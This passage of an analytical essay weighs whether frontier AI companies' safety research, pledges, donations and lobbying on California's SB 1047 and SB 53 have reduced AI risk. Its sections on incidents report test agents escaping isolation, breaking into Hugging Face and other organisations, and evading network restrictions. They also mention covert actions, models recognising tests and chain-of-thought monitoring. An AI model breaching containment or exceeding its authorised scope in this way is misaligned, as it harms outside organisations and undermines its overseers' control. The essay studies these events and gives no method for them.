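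This is close to what Karnofsky means by a cheap safety measure. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published a few months later, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several outside groups urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable. This does not prove that the companies train their own models that way. Outsiders might have found the problem fairly soon anyway, because DeepSeek had released an open-weight model with readable reasoning two months before OpenAI's paper.

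Replaceability therefore reduces the credit for all four results, but by different amounts. The companies were probably weeks or months ahead of outsiders on general methods. Outsiders could not have produced the findings about a particular commercial model without the company's permission. The same is true of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, which required the company's internal data.

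But a company that trains a stronger model creates both the opportunity to study it and part of the need to. If the best models were a year less advanced, researchers could study those instead, and the dangers would also be a year further off. Findings about Claude reduce risk most if they also apply to models that others would have built anyway. The auditing and monitoring results probably apply to them, since other developers use similar training methods.

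### Safety staff, computing power and spending

Anthropic had 5,300 employees in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Ben Todd estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people work full time on loss of control, which gives a rough ceiling for Anthropic's safety staff. If all of them worked at Anthropic, they would make up 19–38% of its workforce. Many work at other companies, universities and nonprofits, so the true share must be a good deal lower.

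Computing power is even harder to divide up. The 5% for safety research in Li Gan's race model is an assumption. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes both capability and safety research, so the safety share can't be calculated from it. Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use.

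OpenAI made the best-known promise in 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. The pledge shrinks as a share of the total as OpenAI buys more computing power. If computing power doubles every year, 20% of the starting amount comes to about 4% of everything the company uses over the four years. If it doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the share is about 0.4%. For comparison, Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

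The share of computing power that goes to safety research could matter a great deal. In Gan's main scenario, a regulator moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially early in the takeoff period. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have had during that period, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Early research helps because its findings reduce the danger at every later stage.

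The computing power could also come from capability research, which would delay stronger models. Gan finds that customers lose less this way than if the company took computing power from them directly, provided capability research uses more than about 64% of the total. By his reading, the company with the 73% figure is above that level, so it could expand safety research with the least loss to customers by slowing capability research. All these results assume that safety research works well enough to justify the loss. Under that assumption, they indicate how much risk a larger share for safety research might remove, but they cannot show how much the companies' research has removed so far.

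In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power and has $131 billion on hand. His figures come from the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. The guess in the argument with Samin was that the world spends $0.1 billion on safety. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, Anthropic could match it with less than 1% of the money it has on hand.

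### Donations from company shares

Anthropic's owners and staff may also give away much of what they have gained. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, followed their promises in the first days after the company's shares began trading in November.

| Source of money | Size | Position on 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion at $87.64 a share | The fund holds the shares, but Anthropic has announced no timetable for grants |
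| Shares pledged by employees | About $23 billion at $95 a share | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| The company's match for those pledges | About $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Voluntary and revocable, with no recipients chosen |
| Gift for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits | $50 million | The first $500,000 has gone to four local causes |

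The first three rows would come to about $144 billion at the 23 November price. At $95 a share, the price early on the first day of trading, they were worth $156 billion. The $500,000 for local causes is tiny by comparison, and none of it was for AI safety. Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes classes that gift as policy spending.

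Nobody knows how much of the pledged money the donors will give to AI safety, and global health and animal welfare organisations are hoping for it too. Even a small fraction could transform the field. One percent of $144 billion is $1.4 billion, more than 14 times the guess for the world's current safety spending.

Timing may be a bigger problem than the amount. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. Donors can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with no deadline for passing the money on. The head of a philanthropic organisation warns in AsiaOne's article that such sums are difficult to spend well. If AI research is accelerating as quickly as METR estimates, money that arrives in several years may come too late to affect the most dangerous period.

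The counterfactual is easier to judge for the company's match than for the employees' own shares. Without Anthropic, some of its staff might have become rich at another AI company and donated anyway. But most other employers would not have offered the match, which transfers value from ordinary shareholders to charity, a cost Weinberg described in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna had already moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025. They are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has long funded AI safety. They were already giving large sums before Anthropic existed, so the company can take credit only for the growth of their stake.

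### When safety research makes AI more capable

Research meant to improve safety can also speed AI up, as in the argument about training with human feedback. In the earlier invented example, each month of acceleration adds 0.3 percentage points of risk, so a safety project that removes 0.1 points would do no net good if it also brought dangerous AI forward by ten days.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Remmelt Ellen, 2024) describes two ways safety research at frontier companies can do harm. First, tools for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn them into products. Second, when safety researchers show that a model could do something dangerous, colleagues who hear about it may decide to build that ability. Among the four results, the first concern applies most clearly to the OpenAI and Apollo study, because a model that follows written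 rules more reliably is also easier to sell. The advice to leave a model's reasoning alone is less of a problem, since it adds nothing to what the model can do.

Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have worried too much about safety research speeding up capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides. Avoiding all work that might improve a model would rule out most practical alignment research. A better test is whether the safety gain is large compared with the speedup, and whether capability researchers would have made the same improvement anyway.

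A gain in capability can also easily look like a gain in safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues combined many models' scores on ordinary tests into one measure of general capability, then checked how strongly scores on safety tests correlated with it. The correlation was strong for many safety tests, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could improve on such a test just by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. The correlation was much weaker for other tests, such as those for resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers recommended that anyone proposing a new safety test report this correlation.

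Their finding concerns measurement and does not show that safety research sped AI up. It does suggest a good check on company results, which is whether a larger model could explain them. The fall in o3's covert actions passes this check better than a rising benchmark score would, because the researchers compared the same model before and after the extra training. The fall could still be explained by the model getting better at recognizing tests.

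### Whether safety teams make companies look safer than they are

Ellen, who also wrote the essay calling Anthropic's leading researchers moderate accelerationists, argues more broadly against safety jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He believes safety researchers cannot catch up while their colleagues keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He expects competition to pull the researchers into commercial work, although his example from Google was second-hand and he could not confirm it. He also says a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

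One commenter replied that refusing the job would change little about this, because the company would hire someone less skilled and less worried, and its safety team would look almost as good to outsiders. The commenter added that a worried employee can influence colleagues' beliefs and report serious misconduct. Ellen asked why nobody had blown the whistle if the companies were already taking such risks. The commenter answered that current models were not yet dangerous enough. Ellen thought that waiting until they were would leave no margin for safety.

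The reply works better for one applicant than for a whole community. If 80,000 Hours and other respected groups stopped recommending these jobs, as Ellen wanted, the companies would lose an endorsement that hiring someone less qualified could not replace. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that the group still thought such jobs could be the best step for some readers. Later, 1,300 employees asked the US government to help pace AI progress. This is some evidence for the optimists, since it shows that many insiders were willing to say that all was not well. But signing a joint public statement is much less risky for an employee than exposing an employer's secrets.

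Safety claims can also vary with the audience. Mowshowitz thinks that in its filing, Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. But companies also have legal reasons to be careful in such documents. If he is right, Anthropic missed a chance to inform the world in the way Karnofsky describes, when investors were watching closely.

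A company's hiring may do harm even if its research is excellent. Karnofsky gave Wiblin a list of 39 useful projects and said that groups outside the companies can achieve just as much. The more good work there is elsewhere, the more the field loses when a company hires the field's best people. Carlsmith recognised this harm but joined Anthropic anyway, because he thought his particular job was better done there and saw some benefit in having many colleagues who shared his concerns.

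### Safety staff who own shares

People who judge whether a model is safe may lose money if they decide that it is not. Giving shares away reduces this conflict less than it might seem. Suppose a long-serving Anthropic employee owns 100 shares and pledges 50 to charity. The company donates three more for each share pledged, so charities receive 200 shares and the employee keeps 50. A fall in the share price now hurts the employee's chosen causes as well as the employee. An employee who cares deeply about those causes may have a stronger reason than before to want the company to succeed.

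Carlsmith considered paying safety staff in cash instead of shares of the same value. That would remove their direct interest in the share price, although they might still fear for their salaries if they caused trouble. If companies expected safety staff to refuse shares without extra cash in return, those jobs would pay much less than capability research, and some good researchers would choose capability research instead. Others in the discussion thought shares could help inside a company, because an employee who argues for a costly delay can point out that they will lose money too. This argument is less likely to reassure the public, since outsiders cannot easily tell which decisions are good for the share price.

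Anthropic has tried to give some control to people without a financial stake in the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust of "financially disinterested" trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders, who own many shares, control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which would leave the final decision with the people with the most money at stake.

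## Have frontier companies kept their safety promises?

A safety framework sets a threshold for each of the capabilities that most worry the company, usually help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The company promises to protect a model better against theft and misuse if tests show that the model has reached a threshold, and in some cases to stop until those protections are ready.

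METR proposed such frameworks in 2023 and compared the companies' versions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, nine of the 12 companies with a framework had set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had set them for halting its development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had done both, while xAI had set conditions only for release. Meta, for example, promised to stop development if a model reached Meta's critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. A promise to halt development is stronger, because an AI system can do harm before it is released.

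The companies write these frameworks themselves and decide whether a model has reached a threshold. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but a company can still change its own rules if it finds them inconvenient.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justified the withdrawal by arguing that the risk depends on every developer. It said that if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless ones would set the field's pace, and the one that paused would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not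 happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay while it has a significant lead, or if all competitors with highly capable models have strong protections and its own are worse. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is what people who fear a race worry about most. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but it did not promise to.

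When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that the thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Laboratory studies did not clearly show that the risk was high either, and stronger models had appeared by the time the studies ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped. The company regarded its filters, which block requests for help with weapons, as a success of the old policy.

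In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, on which it grades itself. One goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

GovAI points out that the old pledge always had an exception. At first it covered only an extreme emergency. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its protections if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive measures. The GovAI researchers disliked the change at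 first, but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some no longer give any weight to AI companies' safety promises.

The timing supports the critics, because Anthropic gave up its promise to stop about nine months before it reported reaching one of the thresholds that the promise covered. In November 2026, it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Under the February policy, Anthropic must then work on better security, keep full records of its AI development and publish a risk report that an outsider reviews. The policy only recommends, for the industry, a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not use the model to cause a catastrophe.

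Dropping a promise adds risk directly only if the company would otherwise have kept it and keeping it would have helped. The GovAI researchers already thought a pause was unlikely. If the chance was one in ten, Anthropic gave up a tenth of the expected benefit of a pause, and in the race models a pause by one company achieves only a fraction of what a joint pause would. Dropping the promise may have done more harm through its effect on other companies' promises.

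### Samin's charges

Mikhail Samin accuses Anthropic of weakening its commitments several times before 2026, sometimes without saying so. Anthropic's policy includes a changelog, so anyone can check part of this:

| Earlier promise | Change, according to Samin | Entry in Anthropic's changelog |
|---|---|---|
| To manage plans and finances so that a pause in training is possible | Dropped in October 2024 | None |
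| To define tests for the next level of danger before training models at the current one | Dropped in October 2024 | Under March 2025, because it added "unnecessary complexity" |
| To protect models against theft by most insiders | Narrowed in May 2025, a week before the release of Claude Opus 4 | Under May 2025, with reasons |

The changelog supports Samin on the promise to prepare for a pause, and largely supports him on the tests. Preparing for a pause demands much less of a company than pausing, so competition is a weak excuse for dropping that promise without notice. Anthropic did record the change on insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it by jailbreaking a model than by stealing one.

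Samin also says that early supporters believed Anthropic would not push the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz and another early investor left talks with Dario Amodei thinking the company would not release its best models until a rival had released something as good. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its competitors on most common tests. Some employees replied that holding back had been a strategy at the time and never an explicit commitment. Samin quotes no written promise, so the dispute depends on what people remember of private conversations. What supporters believed still matters for Anthropic's net effect, because some of them might have refused to give it money, work or approval if they had expected it to push the frontier.

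Anthropic asked some departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that they had signed. It began removing these terms in 2024, and said so after Oliver Habryka had made them public. OpenAI had dropped similar agreements about two months earlier, also after they became known. In its current policy, Anthropic promises not to use such clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. While the companies used these agreements, outsiders had less reason to take former employees' silence as a good sign.

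Samin doubts that Anthropic's formal policy would hold under commercial pressure. He says people familiar with the company's leaders told him that the policy's wording has little to do with what those leaders decide. Outsiders cannot check what these unnamed people told him, but they can compare Anthropic's decisions with the policy when a model nears a threshold.

### OpenAI's profit cap and thresholds

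OpenAI promised early on to limit what its investors could earn. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. The nonprofit kept a stake of about 26% and the right to appoint the board. Sam Altman had said in May that the cap made sense when one organisation might dominate AGI, but not in a field with many strong companies.

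In Li Gan's model, companies race harder when the prize is larger, so removing OpenAI's cap on payouts could increase the pressure to move fast. But the cap would have limited payouts only after enormous profits, so it probably did little to slow OpenAI while it was in place. The new structure may affect safety mainly by making it easier for OpenAI to raise money, which it can spend on larger models.

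OpenAI also loosened its release rules in April 2025. It had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new rules, it could release a high-risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards, and that the update strengthened its requirements for them. The *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards while a critical-risk model is still in development.

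In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI then announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 1 September it classed Astra as critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but only a small group of testers got its full cyber capabilities.

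This did not break the 2025 rules, which allow release once OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient. It would have broken the earlier rule if the risk was still above medium with the safeguards in place. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their rules as their models approached the highest thresholds. They may have learned that the old rules were a poor fit, but rules give the public little protection if companies rewrite them just before they would apply.

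### The Safety Index

The most systematic comparison of the companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gave the experts public documents, test results, news reports and companies' survey answers, all collected by 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey.

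| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall grade** | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| **Score out of 4.3** | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
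| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

DeepSeek and the French company Mistral also failed, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-. The experts graded against fixed standards, so even the best company, with a C+, fell well short. This partly answers a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online material for their book on AI and extinction. They say that observers praise Anthropic only by grading it on a curve, and that nobody in a normal industry would praise a company that knowingly endangers billions of people.

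The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and it was unclear who in the company could stop a release over executives' objections. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisory group. Meta had published a more detailed framework than before, but did not disclose its thresholds and gave its board no power over releases. xAI had published thresholds but had no procedure linking them to release decisions, and the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

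The same four companies also dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept its promise to limit use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. The reviewers still criticised some of its military work.

The overall grade gives existential safety no more weight than any other area. If Anthropic had received an F for existential safety, its overall score would have fallen only to about 2.4, still the highest of the nine companies. The existential safety row is therefore more useful than the overall grade to someone concerned mainly with catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grade in that row, and Google DeepMind's is slightly lower.

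The institute accepts that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. It also cannot see how well they guard their models against theft, and its method may undervalue safety culture. A company that documents its practices well can therefore score better than an equally careful one that publishes less. The index also doesn't measure how much a company speeds up AI development or puts pressure on its rivals, so a company could earn an A and still make AI less safe overall.

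Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the approach penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's co-founders, was also an early investor in Anthropic, the highest-ranked company. But the institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and they set the grades.

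### Agents that broke into other organisations

The index's evidence ended weeks before the most serious known failure. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day, and later asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to assess the agents' behaviour.

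METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI now requires closer monitoring in its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing power they need.

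Whether the agents crossed OpenAI's critical threshold is disputed. One expert told Fortune (2026) that they did on a plain reading of the framework, because they worked alone over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. But the threshold requires flaws "of all severity levels", which makes the answer arguable, and OpenAI did not answer the question directly. It is hard to hold a company to its promise if experts cannot tell from the text whether it has crossed its own threshold.

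Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported. The incidents went back to April, and harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The damage was small compared with a catastrophe, but the failures are strong evidence that neither company could reliably contain its agents. Because models from both companies behaved this way within a few months, another developer would probably have had a similar incident soon even if OpenAI had not existed. Early disclosure is also valuable. If Anthropic had noticed and reported its first break-in in April, OpenAI would have had about three months to check its tests before the attack on Hugging Face.

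The attack may have reduced risk by alerting people while the harm was still limited. OpenAI can take credit for letting outsiders investigate, but not for the alarm, which resulted from its own mistake and was first raised by Hugging Face.

### Pauses and a shelved release

Both companies held back some work afterwards:

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
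| August | Anthropic | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and cyber tests by outside partners |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next base model, by at least six weeks, and the general release of new advanced models |

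OpenAI's pauses were mostly reactive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August measures to the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible critical capability. OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. A careful company would at least stop to repair a failed safeguard, and the second failure came within weeks of the first pause.

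OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of those results, before any customer could use it. The safety benefit would be smaller if a rival released an equally unreliable model, or if OpenAI kept using Astra widely inside the company.

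Anthropic's November delay did not follow an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of its developers, so how they build it matters as well as whether they do. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay gives up about half of it.

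thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives Anthropic a mixed record, because it sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes does not. He also thinks that even its own standards are far too low.

The November decision was Anthropic's first big test as a listed company, when it was worth about $1.3 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei described the delays as costly, but the shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have thought that a reputation for safety was worth more than the six weeks lost, or may not have expected Anthropic to lose its lead. Either way, Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which lost it a contract, is stronger evidence than the delay that it will sacrifice money for safety.

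## Have frontier companies helped or hindered regulation and a coordinated slowdown?

A law applies to a company's rivals too, and the company cannot rewrite it alone, as it can its own safety rules. In the race models, a common rule lowers the risk far more than restraint by one company. A company's influence on regulation could therefore affect safety more than its own pauses do. The best evidence comes from US state bills, especially in California, because companies gave lawmakers their opinions in writing.

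### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write plans for preventing catastrophes, submit them to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats. The bill would also have required outside audits from 2028, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

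OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener. It argued mainly that rules on frontier models affect national security and American competitiveness, so the federal government should make them. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply is nearly fair, because OpenAI's main argument would apply to almost any state law on catastrophic risk. OpenAI named three federal bills it supported. By its own account they would back a government safety institute, widen access to research resources and strengthen AI education, so none was a substitute for SB 1047.

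Google and Meta sent letters of concern about the bill, ThePrint reported. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, wrote that it would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in AI. Elon Musk gave the bill a lukewarm endorsement, according to Pluribus News. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) describes a letter in which two former OpenAI researchers criticised the company's opposition. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm.

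The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it was too strict on basic uses of those models. But he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act.

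Newsom therefore does not seem to have taken his reasons from OpenAI's letter. But he began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the industry's importance to the state may have influenced him. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress had also spoken against the bill. It might have failed even without any one company's opposition, but the combined opposition may have been decisive.

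### California's SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. According to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), it built on the recommendations of a report that Newsom requested after the veto. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on the risks of each new model, and give staff a way to report serious dangers anonymously.

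The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this "a very light-touch approach". The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. An earlier version allowed fines of up to $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed both provisions, and the committee says they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

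| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then called the bill probably worthwhile without formally supporting it | Supported it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, but registered no position with the committee |
| Meta | Objected to it | Spoke against it, but registered no position |
| Google | Objected to it | Registered no position |
| xAI | Musk gave it lukewarm support | Registered no position |

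Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). The committee's list of opponents consists of trade associations, such as the Chamber of Progress and TechNet. But Government Technology counts Meta and OpenAI among the largest and most vocal opponents, so the official list understates AI companies' resistance.

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf while the legislature was considering SB 53, though he did not name the bill. He asked California to treat a company as complying with its rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had just said it would sign the European code and was already working with the federal agency, so his proposal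 would have required little more of the company. The final law lets California accept federal rules in place of its own only if they are at least as strict. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI said it was pleased with this path to "harmonization with the federal government", according to Tech Policy Press.

Legislators weakened the law's reporting requirements by limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A company that loses control of a model must report it as a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the law probably required a report only if the attack fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

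Within six weeks of the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted the state to require companies to monitor for break-ins and similar incidents while they train and test models, and to strengthen cybersecurity rules. In September, OpenAI also called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters.

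Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of such rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the protections may still be necessary. OpenAI had already begun paying for more monitoring, so a rule that made its rivals pay too would help it commercially. But in most of the race models' scenarios, more competitors mean more risk, so a barrier to new ones could improve safety. It would also give more power to the few companies already at the frontier.

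### Samin's charges against Anthropic

Mikhail Samin, who accused Anthropic of weakening its safety promises, also says that it tried to water down and kill SB 1047 while its staff believed that it cautiously supported the bill. He relies partly on unnamed sources, but anyone can check several of his charges against the letter in which Anthropic (2024) set out its proposed changes:

| Samin's charge | What Anthropic asked for in July 2024 |
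|---|---|
| It opposed any enforcement before a catastrophe | Much less enforcement, but still some if a company had no plan, ignored its plan, lied about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk |
| It opposed a duty to write safety plans | A duty to write and publish a plan, with the contents up to the company |
| It wanted to remove protection for whistleblowers | Protection only for employees, and only for reports of false statements or broken plans |
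| It opposed a new state agency | No new agency |
| It opposed a rule that cloud companies identify large customers | No such rule, because federal requirements already covered this |

Samin overstates the first three charges and is right about the other two. He suspects that Anthropic opposed the rule on cloud customers to please Amazon, its investor and partner, but the letter does not establish the company's motive. He also repeats a complaint by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, that Anthropic's amendments were a procedural trick. Samin says the amendments would have given every committee in the legislature another chance to kill the bill. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety and move it away from approaches that were not adaptable enough.

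Anthropic's main defence was that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. Its leaders had spent months writing its own framework, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company feared that officials would require developers to use the wrong methods. A supporter of SB 1047 who answered Samin online similarly thought it sensible to require every company to have a safety framework, but a serious mistake to fix its contents according to the ideas of 2023.

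The weakness of Anthropic's proposal was that a company could publish a poor plan, follow it and face no penalty until something went badly wrong. Anthropic wanted courts to consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company was liable for a catastrophe. The threat of a lawsuit could deter a company from risking a large cyberattack. Because no one could sue after human extinction, the threat would do much less to deter a company from risking that.

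Samin is also right that Anthropic never formally supported the amended bill. In his August letter to Newsom (Anthropic 2024), Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. Anthropic had stated its position in the subject line of its July letter, but the August subject line gave only the bill's number and author. Samin says the governor's staff would therefore not have filed the August letter as support.

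Amodei described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version Anthropic wanted. By Samin's count, legislators had fully met five of Anthropic's requests, partly met three and rejected one. Wiener said the amendments took the company's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Anthropic did not break a promise, because it had promised support only if legislators made all of its changes. But Amodei also wrote that serious misuse might be one to three years away and that Congress would probably not act in time. Someone who believed both things had a strong reason to ask Newsom to sign. As Samin accepts, the letter helped the bill more than silence would have. He also thinks the other companies behaved worse.

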